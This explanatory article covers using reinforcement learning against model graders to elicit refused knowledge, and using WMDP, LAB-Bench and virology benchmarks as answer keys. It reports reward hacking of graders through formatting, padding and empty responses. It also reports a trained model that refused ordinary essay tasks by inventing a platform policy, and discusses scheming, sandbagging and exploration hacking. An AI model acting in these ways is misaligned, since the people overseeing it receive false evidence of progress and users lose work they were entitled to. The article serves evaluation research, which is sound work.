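# Using hazardous-knowledge benchmarks to check model-graded elicitation

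## What is model-graded elicitation, and why is a rising reward not enough?

Elicitation means getting a large language model to show knowledge or skill that it has but does not display by default. Developers train most public models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to decline harmful requests, so a model will usually refuse a question about a dangerous pathogen whether or not it could have answered. Developers and outside evaluators attempt elicitation to learn what a model could contribute to harm if its refusals failed.

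In model-graded elicitation, the evaluator trains the model further by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A second language model, the grader, provides the reward by scoring each answer, often against a written rubric. If the training works, the average score rises, but the rise is hard to interpret. The model may have had the knowledge all along and begun to use it in its answers. It may only have become more willing to answer, well or badly, or it may have drifted towards wrong answers that the grader scores highly. Hazardous-knowledge benchmarks test knowledge related to dangerous work, usually through safer proxy questions. Those with answers fixed in advance give evaluators a check that does not depend on the grader's scores.

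### What a refusal leaves open

Suppose an evaluator asks a refusal-trained model a hundred questions and it refuses to answer any of them. The evaluator can't tell from the refusals whether the model knows all of the answers or none.

Models also refuse for different reasons. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) separates refusals due to lack of knowledge ("I don't know") from refusals for safety ("I can't help with that"). Ordinary models learn the two at different stages of training and from different data, so the researchers trained their own variants to do both under one protocol. The order mattered. When safety training came first, the variants refused harmful requests at a high rate but lost general ability and factual accuracy. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a model that refuses always has its knowledge intact, since the training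 that produces refusals can also reduce that knowledge.

A model's answers sometimes reveal knowledge that it was trained to withhold. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models whose Chinese developers had trained them to censor political subjects. The Qwen3 models often made false statements about the 1989 Tiananmen protests but occasionally answered correctly, which is good evidence that they had the knowledge. If a model always refuses, there is no such evidence, and the evaluator has to change something about the model to learn more.

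### Training on correct answers

The most direct change is supervised fine-tuning. The evaluator collects questions with correct answers, trains the model to reproduce the answers, and then asks it new questions of the same kind. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, an analysis from an AI safety research group, sets out what this buys. Provided that the new questions resemble the training questions, performance afterwards should reach at least

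min(quality of the demonstrations, the model's ability to imitate them).

For example, suppose a model is trained on grandmasters' chess moves. If it still plays worse than a grandmaster, it probably could not play at that level before training either. If it now plays as well as a grandmaster, it may have been capable of more, because the demonstrations stop at grandmaster level. The first conclusion can be wrong, because a model may be able to solve a problem in a way no human would, yet fail when it has to copy the human method.

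For hazardous knowledge, the method needs correct harmful answers, which are hard to get. Few people have the expertise to write them, and those who do may reasonably prefer not to, since a file of such answers is itself a hazard that someone must store and guard. The answers also make the results harder to interpret, because a model that does well after seeing them may have learned part of what it shows from them. Redwood Research adds two obstacles that are unrelated to danger. Recent models use very long chains of reasoning, which are too expensive to obtain except by sampling them from such a model. And when an evaluator wants performance beyond that of humans and trusted models, nobody can supply the demonstrations.

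### Training against a grader

Reinforcement learning can train a model without demonstrations, as long as there is some way to tell a better answer from a worse one. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a commercial service that the company is winding down, describes the training cycle. The model produces several answers to the same question, a grader scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's graders return scores from 0 to 1 and can give partial credit.

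A rubric turns the grader's judgment into such a number. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which applied the idea to medicine and science, a language model used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question, and marked each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a paper on scoring essays and writing feedback on them, gives the usual formula. The judge decides separately on each item j, each verdict c_j has a weight w_j, and the reward is Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j. An evaluator without correct answers has no such reference answer to build a rubric from, and must rely on the grader's own idea of what a good answer contains.

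For example, a model might be asked the harmless question of why a sourdough starter needs regular feeding. The rubric gives four points for saying that the microbes use up the food in the flour, two for saying that acid builds up, two for stating how often to feed the starter, and two for a clear layout. The model writes four answers. The first is a refusal and scores 0. The second is clearly laid out but has none of the facts, and scores 0.2. The third mentions the food and the acid but is poorly organized, and scores 0.6. The fourth gives the same two facts with a clear layout and scores 0.8.

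The training algorithm does not use these scores as they stand. Under group relative policy optimization, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and many later projects adopted, it compares each answer with the others to the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

r_i is the score of answer i, and A_i, its "advantage", determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely, and how strongly. The mean of the four scores is 0.4. The squared distances from the mean are 0.16, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.1. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.1, about 0.316.

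| Answer | Score | Distance from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −0.4 | −1.26 |
| Neat, no facts | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.63 |
| Two facts, muddled | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| The same two facts, neat | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.26 |

These values follow the version of the formula in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), which averages the squared distances over all the answers in the group. Software that divides by one fewer than the number of answers gives about ±1.10 and ±0.55, with the same ranking. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. To prevent abrupt changes, the algorithm limits how far a single update can move the model, and a penalty discourages the model from moving too far from a fixed earlier version of itself.

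If all the answers in a group are refusals and all score zero, every distance from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. OpenAI warns customers that a model with a 0% success rate on a task cannot improve by this method. Larger groups make it more likely that at least one answer is an attempt. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) sampled 16 answers per question, and a model that refuses 99% of the time would produce at least one attempt in only about 15% of such groups. With the 64 answers per question used in *DeepSeekMath*, the figure is about 47%. A flat reward therefore does not show that the model lacks the knowledge, because the model may never have made an attempt for the training to reinforce.

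Late in training, small differences in score can have a large effect, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. Four answers that score 0.78, 0.78, 0.80 and 0.80 receive advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1, the same as if they had scored 0, 0, 1 and 1. Once the model has stopped refusing and its answers contain much the same facts, the grader's slight preference for headings or a confident tone can drive training as strongly as a large difference in content would.

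### Three ways for the reward to rise

The sourdough answers differ in three respects, and a run can improve its reward through any of them.

The reward can rise simply because the model refuses less often. If refusals score zero, the average reward equals the answer rate (the share of questions to which the model gives a scorable answer) multiplied by the average score of those answers. Suppose the answers average 0.6 throughout a run while the answer rate goes from 10% to 90%. The reward rises from 0.06 to 0.54, a ninefold gain, although the answers are no better. The higher answer rate is useful, since an evaluator cannot measure knowledge in a model that refuses to answer. But it is a change in behaviour, and a model that guessed at every question could show the same gain if its guesses looked plausible enough to the grader.

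The third and fourth sourdough answers contain the same facts, but training reinforces the neater one twice as strongly. Other aspects of presentation, such as length, technical vocabulary and a confident tone, can also raise a score. When they do so without making the answer more correct or useful, it is called grader exploitation. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because of this risk.

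The evaluator is looking for a gain in correct content. That gain may come from knowledge the model had before the run or from something it learned during training, and only the first counts as elicitation.

The best evidence from recent experiments on how much each contributes in practice comes from a harmless task. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) carried out 814 training runs in which models of 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.5. Either an answer key or one of several language models determined which answers were correct. The researchers then tested the trained models on new questions.

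Training can greatly change a model's willingness to answer while leaving its knowledge almost intact. After training with one strict judge, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the capitals of former states that it had known before, including Rome for the Roman Empire. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had been refusing to name. This is the reverse of elicitation, because the training made the model less willing to show what it knew.

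The form of the answers also carried over to new questions. In all 8 runs where the grader rewarded long answers, the model gave long answers to new questions. Correctness barely changed. When the grader had the right answers or was much stronger than the model being trained, between 1.5% and 2% of answers went from wrong to right, and nearly as many went from right to wrong. After comparing these runs with runs whose grader had no outside knowledge, Yue and Vance attribute corrections in about 1% of answers to the grader's knowledge.

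That last figure is encouraging for elicitation. If a model learns so little from its grader, then a correct answer to a new question after training probably reflects something the model could already do. *DeepSeekMath* supports this. Reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer among many samples correct more often, but did not make it more likely that at least one of the samples was correct. The training made the model produce correct answers more reliably, while the range of problems it could solve stayed about the same.

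This evidence has limits. Yue and Vance used small models, short factual questions and a penalty that kept the models close to their starting point, and their one attempt at a task about refusals was inconclusive. Form and content are also hard to separate. Under one judge, the Llama model began to answer in full sentences, and on one question set it correctly answered a third of the questions it had previously got wrong. Longer training with reliable rewards can also do far more than improve the form of existing answers. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with rules that checked its final answers, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It is debatable whether that ability was latent or new. Either way, an evaluator who sees a gain that large after a long run would be rash to report all of it as knowledge the model had been withholding.

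### Refusal as a stand-in for concealment

Interest in the method goes beyond dangerous subjects. Some safety researchers worry about scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own aims while appearing cooperative. Such a system might underperform on purpose, for instance on a test of whether it is dangerous. Researchers usually study this by training a model to misbehave and then trying to remove the misbehaviour, but it can be suspiciously easy to remove, perhaps because it is shallow.

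In *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, posted on the Redwood Research blog on 4 July 2025, Stastny suggested working instead with a deeply ingrained behaviour that models already have. His first example is gaming rewards, and his second is refusal. A model trained to refuse may well have the information it withholds, so the question is whether researchers can train it to give correct answers without showing it any. One method he lists is reinforcement learning in which a model grades the answers for usefulness. The grader may already contain the correct information, but the researchers are not allowed to train it on the correct answers either.

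This training can fail unnoticed if the model starts answering and the grader scores its answers highly even though they are false. Stastny therefore sets conditions on the questions. They must be harmful enough that even models with a permissive reputation refuse them. It must also be possible to judge unambiguously whether any answer is truthful and helpful, and the researchers must have a way to get the correct answer without asking a language model. The last condition lets them measure whether the training worked. They keep the correct answers out of training entirely and use them only to score the result, so that they don't mistake more willing or polished answers for more truthful ones.

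Language models are ruled out as the source of the answer key because a key written by one model and a grader built on another may share mistakes. A wrong answer could then match the key and also be accepted by the grader, so agreement between models is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. Yue and Vance provide some evidence of shared mistakes. They compared judges from four laboratories and found that when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88% of cases.

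Casademunt and colleagues used the approach that Stastny excludes. To compile facts about censored subjects, they drew 20 responses per question from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model without that censorship. They kept only facts that appeared at least three times and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash verify each one. Gemini 3 Flash also scored the censored models' answers. This is probably good enough for well-documented public history, since a reader can look up what happened in 1989. The same procedure would be much harder to trust in a specialised laboratory subject, where models may repeat the same published error and few readers could catch it.

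The analogy is loose in one important respect: a refusal-trained model refuses openly and presumably has no plan to defeat the training. Redwood Research describes a scheming model that could deliberately avoid answers that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them, a tactic called exploration hacking. Success with refusals would therefore be little evidence that the method works on a model that hides its knowledge strategically. Failure would be more informative, because it would mean that the method cannot recover knowledge even from a model that is not trying to resist training.

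In either case, the experiment is no more reliable than its answer key. For dangerous subjects, someone has to write that key without producing the hazardous file that made supervised fine-tuning unattractive. Benchmarks such as WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test are the closest available approximations to such a key.

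## How can an answer satisfy a model grader without being correct?

A model grader without an answer key must judge whether an answer is correct from the text it is given and what it learned in training. Anything in the answer that makes it seem more likely to be correct can raise the score, and reinforcement learning then produces more of whatever scored well.

In *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a set of general-knowledge questions with GPT-4o as the grader. During training, they tested it on SimpleQA, a separate set of short factual questions. Around step 400, its graded accuracy on SimpleQA jumped from about 5% to about 95%, but only 6.7% of the responses graded correct contained the reference answer. The model had begun formatting its responses with headers, bullet points, bold type and a "Key context" label, which GPT-4o marked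 as correct even though the model had learned nothing new about the questions. The other models in the same experiments behaved normally, so the exploit depended on the model in training as well as on the grader.

### Graders with and without a reference answer

Some graders receive a reference answer and only have to compare it with the response. Others see just the question and the response, which makes grading much harder. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a grader's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Guessing would score 0.5. The grader scored 0.645 unaided, 0.852 with the relevant background knowledge in its prompt, and 0.919 with a reference answer instead. Part of the gain from the reference answer comes from simple text matching, because a correct answer often repeats the reference almost word for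 word.

Graders tend to err on the side of generosity when they have no reference answer. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested graders in three languages and found that they tended to give credit for incorrect answers. Adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and a sample of human labels generally supported the new verdicts. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 graders rate responses to 5,000 prompts. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale and changed from one run to the next. In training, generosity does more harm than strictness, because rejecting a good answer wastes a sample, while accepting a bad one trains the model to write more like it.

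A grader usually has no reference answer for questions about dangerous subjects, for the same reasons that correct answers are hard to obtain for supervised fine-tuning. The questions also often ask for an explanation or a plan, so several quite different responses may be good. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. In a test on 310 summaries, a grader with a reference summary flagged more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was within noise under one of two scoring methods.

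### Length, vocabulary and tone

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) lists biases that earlier researchers found in model graders, which favour responses that are longer, are better formatted or express no doubt. *JudgeProfile* (2026) covers many more traits and reports how well each one predicts graders' preferences, where 50% would mean no connection. The figure is 64.9% for assertiveness, 64.7% for depth, 63.7% for technicality and 63.5% for level of detail, compared with 58.7% for verbosity.

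These are correlations, and a detailed technical answer is often the better one. The preference becomes a problem when a model learns to produce technical vocabulary without the understanding that normally goes with it. Harmfulness counts against an answer in the same data, at 39.3%. A grader with that preference could mark down a correct answer to a dangerous question for being harmful, which would hide knowledge the evaluator is looking for.

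The evidence that model graders favor a confident tone is mixed. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) introduces a test of 5,120 short factual items in English, Hindi, Hinglish and Bengali, balanced between assertive and hedged wording and between correct and incorrect answers. A small pilot had suggested a large penalty for hedging, but the paper's title describes confidence as a tie-breaker, which is a milder fault. Even a tie-breaker can matter in training when a group's answers are otherwise equal.

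Length can raise a reward even when every added statement is true. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, re-ran five published methods for making models more accurate. One of them, FactGRPO, splits a long response into T separate claims, checks them against evidence, and bases most of the reward on

S / (1 + T),

where S is the number of claims that the evidence supports. Suppose a model explains why a sourdough starter needs feeding in four true claims. The formula gives 4/5, or 0.80. If the model adds five true claims about the history of bread, it gives 9/10, or 0.90. The full reward also includes a relevance score from a model grader, but that score contributed too little to offset the effect. Across the biographies that the trained model wrote, the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, and 36% of the biographies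 contained some.

Amatya and colleagues labelled claims for relevance and counted only those that addressed the prompt. Precision, the share of claims that evidence supports, then fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general instructions for all the methods that gave long answers. Those drops are probably too large, because in a human audit the relevance filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The experiment establishes that padding earns reward, which a model could learn to exploit in a longer training run. It does not show that the reward caused the padding, since other methods' responses contained about as much of it, and the re-run of FactGRPO used a tenth of the published training steps, during which its reward stayed flat.

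### Answers with no content

Graders can also pass a response that contains no answer, even when they are given the reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), often just an opening such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", and the grader kept rewarding them.

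The researchers then submitted ten such empty responses, some of them only a punctuation mark or a blank space, to graders on five sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions. None of the responses answered anything, so every acceptance could be counted as an error without further judgment. Separately, the researchers compared the graders' verdicts on 500 ordinary answers with human verdicts. They reported agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

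| Grader | Agreement with humans on ordinary answers | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A grader's agreement with people on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how it handles empty responses. Qwen2.5-72B matched the human verdicts better than the 7-billion-parameter version did, but it accepted about five times as many empty responses. The researchers made their repaired grader, Master-RM-7B, from the 7-billion-parameter model.

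Most of these graders are now old, and some newer ones are harder to fool. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried 14 kinds of empty or manipulative response on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted each kind on at most 1.5% of the problems. Another 2026 model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was nearly as strict, except that it accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7% of them. A model in training can exploit a single weakness of that kind if it happens to find it.

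To predict which weakness a model would find, Lyu and colleagues multiplied the rate at which the model produces a pattern by the rate at which the grader accepts it. They reasoned that training can reinforce a pattern only if both happen. Each training step in their experiments used 256 responses, so a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and passes 60% of the time would earn about six rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% and passes 90% of the time would earn fewer than one, which makes it the lesser danger even though the grader misses it more often.

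To test this, they added the patterns to a small model's fine-tuning data in varying amounts, then trained the model on mathematics problems in 36 runs, using seven graders. A rule-based checker, which was hidden from the model and did not affect the reward, recorded which answers were correct. The model began to exploit the grader in 12 runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest product of the two rates in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. Accuracy on ordinary answers again did not protect a grader from being exploited. On hard problems, a grader with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three seeds, while the less accurate model it was built from was exploited in only one.

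Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems. When few answers in a group succeed, each success receives a large advantage. Under the formula of Lyu and colleagues, if the grader accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5; if it accepts seven, each gets about 0.35. Early in the training of a refusal-trained model, most answers may still be refusals, so the first response the grader accepts would strongly influence the model, whether it was a real attempt or an empty phrase.

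This does not happen in every run. Before Lyu and colleagues added the patterns, only 19 of the small model's 174,760 responses matched any of them, and the three runs without added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Larger models and longer runs may turn up more of these patterns.

### Mistakes the grader does not notice

A wrong answer can also look like a sincere and complete attempt. If the grader can't detect the mistake, or would make the same one, it has no basis for lowering the score. *No Free Labels* (2025) found that graders struggle to grade answers to questions that they cannot answer themselves.

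Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, builds on an experiment in which a small model was trained on school arithmetic against its own verdicts. The model became more convincing but no more accurate. The share of its answers that passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that matched an answer key, which the grader never saw, stayed at 0.20.

In Gozel's own experiment, which involved no training, a program repeatedly prompted Claude Sonnet 5 for solutions to small coding tasks, kept the two best-scoring solutions and used them to seed the next batch. Half of the score came from tests that the program could see and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader. One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. In two runs of 96 solutions each, 90 and 93 solutions scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests. The winning solution also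 merged ranges that had a gap between them, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The grader cited the line that caused this error as evidence that the solution was correct.

When Gozel asked the grader to solve the task itself, it succeeded in only one of three attempts, and its solutions contained variants of the same misunderstanding. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the task in all three attempts. When used as the grader, it wrongly accepted only 4 of 96 solutions. A model's general strength was therefore a poor guide to whether it could grade this task.

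Whether a grader penalizes a mistake also depends on the grading format. In a January 2026 chemistry study that planted mistakes in answers, a keyword rubric lowered the score for 10.5% of the mistakes, while a grader that compared answers lowered it for 50.9%.

Graders tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of consulting several. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one grader made on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria. Three language models repeated the error in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% that independent mistakes would produce. The median verdict of the three was never more accurate than the best single grader and trailed it by up to 12.8 points.

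### What happens with a stronger grader

An obvious response is to use a grader that reasons before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on general writing and assistance tasks in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They chose gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as their standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores. Some of these graders reasoned first and others gave the score directly. The researchers then trained three other models against the graders for up to 1,200 steps and used gpt-oss-120b to score the results separately.

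Every model trained against a grader that did not reason ended up severely exploiting it. The model's training reward climbed towards the maximum while its score from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger graders only delayed this. A penalty for moving far from the starting model did not prevent it, and neither did detailed rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b. The rubrics raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter grader's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 41.7 to 60.9, on a scale where 100 is perfect. They raised a trained grader's agreement from 87.8 to 89.7, but models trained against that grader still exploited it.

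Models trained against the reasoning graders also scored highly with gpt-oss-120b. When the researchers read the responses, they found that one model, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it said that platform policy forbade the task, added a line suggesting that its response had ended, praised its own refusal and made up a policy that banned such essays. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the grading instructions to target it, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

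The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which a different grader, GPT-4.1, compares responses in pairs. The model scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. Such a result would seriously mislead someone trying to elicit knowledge from a refusal-trained model, because the reward, a much larger grader and a public benchmark all indicated progress while the model was declining to do the work. Using a second model grader did not reveal the problem, though counting refusals would have done so immediately.

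### Where graders agree with people

Graders can be very good at judging ordinary answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a grader's verdicts on answers to legal questions with those of human raters, who had the official answers and the relevant documents. The grader and the humans agreed in 88.3% of cases. Most disagreements arose because the grader was stricter, often rejecting answers that were right but vague. Passing wrong answers is the error that matters most in training, and the grader passed only about 3% of the answers that the humans had marked wrong.

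*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that LLM judges classified answers as correct or not with 96 to 97% accuracy, but with roughly 60 to 70% accuracy on the ambiguous items. People also have trouble with unclear cases. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 78% of claims, while the automatic scorer matched their eventual consensus on 84%.

Model graders can also be more accurate than simple programs. Zhao and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 was 95.7% accurate on VerifyBench, a human-checked test of graders' verdicts on several types of answer, while a rule-based checker was 67.0% accurate. A program can compare numbers or multiple-choice letters well, but it may reject a correct answer that takes an unexpected form. Without a model grader, open-ended answers to thousands of questions would often go ungraded.

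These agreement figures are limited because they usually come from answers that nobody had selected for high scores from the grader. Training does select for high scores, so a grader with a 3% error rate at the start of a run may have a much higher one at the end, when the model has learned to write the kind of answer the grader misjudges.

### Changes that help

Giving a grader a correct reference answer improves its grading substantially, but Zhao and colleagues' graders accepted empty responses even when they had one. Showing Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the reference, without the question, reduced its average acceptance rate for these responses on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a grader often needs to see those questions to judge the answers.

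Retraining the grader worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained graders almost never accepted an empty response, and their agreement with people did not fall. But the fix covers only one type of exploit and does not give a grader knowledge it lacks.

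Using a larger grader, or having it reason for longer, helps only sometimes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 graders from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and found a robust gain only in the step from 1.7 to 4 billion. Stronger graders were still biased towards long answers, though less so. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, longer reasoning raised a grader's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 79.9 to 89.3, but *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* found that reasoning effort barely affected accuracy (96.5% against 96.4%). Reasoning can also make a grader worse. When Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B reason step by step and vote over five attempts, it accepted 87.6% of empty responses on school arithmetic, up from 12.8%.

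Arena-Hard can adjust its scores for length and formatting, but this does not stop every exploit. Another of Liu and colleagues' models, trained against a grader that compares pairs of responses, won more than 95% of its comparisons without the adjustment. It still scored 90.8% on creative writing with the adjustment, because its exploit did not rely on length. Scoring the proportion of supported claims removes the incentive to pad but favours responses that make very few claims. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, the method with the highest precision on biographies averaged 0.6 claims per response.

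Telling a model grader to be strict is easy and moderately useful. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) studied graders that handle both images and text, and found that wrong answers did better with a plausible explanation. Telling the graders to decide conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and having them answer the question first increased it by 13%. The effects varied between graders, and one rejected slightly fewer wrong answers under the conservative instruction.

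In a stricter version of answering first, the grader must commit to its own answer before it sees the response, and accept only a match. In the earlier arithmetic work that Gozel builds on, this reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 0.719 to 0.012. Gozel found this method in none of the 24 relevant default configurations of popular evaluation software. On the range-merging task, it reduced the number of high-scoring failures from 90 and 93 to zero. On a duration-parsing task, the number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the grader's own answer was wrong and the search moved towards it.

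The grader's knowledge therefore limits this defence, but an evaluator can measure that knowledge in advance. Gozel had each grader attempt the tasks and scored the attempts with tests the grader had never seen, which cost about 3 pence for the smaller model and 15 pence for the larger. The results predicted where committing first would help and where it would do harm. In biology or chemistry, the same check needs questions whose answers experts have already settled.

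## What do WMDP, LAB-Bench and the virology tests ask?

WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test supply questions of that kind, and a short program can score the answers. The tests differ in how close their questions come to dangerous subjects, what score blind guessing would get, and whether a model can decline to answer. An evaluator needs these details to interpret a score. For example, 50% is mediocre on WMDP's biology questions but more than twice the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test.

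### WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote it. Li, Pan and colleagues explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) that governments and AI companies were keeping their own tests of dangerous knowledge private, and that those tests covered only a few specific routes to harm. The consortium published WMDP to let any researcher measure such knowledge and to provide a test for unlearning, which is training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a model. The first release had 4,157 questions, so the earliest scores come from a slightly different test.

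A public test of dangerous knowledge could teach people some of it, so the questions cover proxy knowledge, meaning facts that someone would need before a hazardous step, that are closely related to it, or that form a small part of it. The consortium chose these facts by drawing up a threat model for each field, which describes what an attacker would have to do and know. Many of the biology questions came from open-access papers. More than 60% of the cybersecurity questions concern finding weaknesses in software or preparing to use them, and nearly a third of the chemistry questions test general knowledge.

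The consortium then asked experts in each field to flag sensitive questions, and dropped every question they flagged. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked each question in those fields. Outside lawyers also helped assess the set against US export controls.

A question in the same format on a harmless subject might be:

Which gas makes bread dough rise?

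- A. Oxygen
- B. Carbon dioxide
- C. Nitrogen
- D. Methane

The answer is B, and a model that guesses at random will be right a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and took the most probable letter as its choice, without having it write an answer. A model cannot refuse under this method, because one of the four letters is always the most probable.

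Other evaluators let the model write its answer, so it can refuse. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses a coding model for dangerous capabilities and compares it with three other open models. One of these, gpt-oss-120b, refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, while the other models refused none.

Those low refusal rates let an evaluator learn a good deal about what a refusal-trained model knows before trying any elicitation. They also make WMDP a poor fit for the refusal experiment Stastny proposed. WMDP provides the answer key he asked for, but most of its questions are too mild to trigger refusals.

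Some critics argue that attackers are held back mainly by the difficulty of obtaining materials and equipment, rather than by a lack of knowledge. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make those things easier to get, and that some kinds of knowledge help people around the obstacles. They add that knowing about more dangerous threats increases the expected harm even if the obstacles remain. This is a reasonable case for measuring knowledge, but it does not establish how much the knowledge measured by a given WMDP score adds to the danger. Li and colleagues modestly suggest using the score as a trigger for closer testing by biosecurity experts.

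The WMDP paper also gives weak evidence that its proxy questions track more hazardous knowledge. An unlearning method aimed at WMDP's topics also lowered performance on a private set of more sensitive biology questions. The evidence is weak because the method removed general virology knowledge too. It cut the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on WMDP's biology questions and from 52.4% to 25.9% on the virology section of a general exam. A method that removes most of a model's virology knowledge would lower its score on almost any virology test.

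### LAB-Bench

LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, measures how well AI systems handle practical research tasks, such as searching the literature, reading figures and working with DNA sequences. FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, released it in 2024, and anyone can download the questions. It was not designed with weapons in mind, but safety evaluators use it because many of the same skills would help with dangerous work.

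The question families that matter most here are ProtocolQA, SeqQA and CloningScenarios. A fourth, LitQA, covers details that usually appear in one particular paper, so it measures the ability to find that paper more than what the model already knows. In Meta's tests, search tools greatly raised LitQA scores.

ProtocolQA is about troubleshooting. A protocol is the written procedure for an experiment. The question writers took published protocols, changed or removed a step, and described the disappointing result that would follow. The model has to identify the change that would put it right. Meta's version has 82 questions. Here is a harmless equivalent:

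A cook heats milk to 85 °C, immediately stirs in a spoonful of live yogurt, and keeps the mixture at 43 °C for eight hours. The milk does not thicken. What should the cook change?

- A. Heat the milk to 95 °C
- B. Let the milk cool to 43 °C before adding the yogurt
- C. Add half as much yogurt
- D. Stir for longer
- E. There is not enough information to answer

The answer is B because the hot milk killed the bacteria that turn it into yogurt. Textbook knowledge that heat kills bacteria might not be enough for a model to find the fault in the procedure, so the question tests a little more than recall.

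SeqQA covers 15 kinds of routine work with DNA and protein sequences. One is choosing primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark the section a laboratory will copy. A very simple question would ask for the reverse complement of AATGCC, which means replacing each letter with its pairing partner (A with T, C with G) and reading the result backwards. The answer is GGCATT. Ordinary software does this instantly, but a language model without tools has to work through the letters and may make a mistake.

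Meta ran SeqQA both with and without a set of Python tools for handling DNA. Running it with tools is closer to how a biologist works, but the version without them is often more useful for checking elicitation because, as Meta notes, good tools can hide differences between models.

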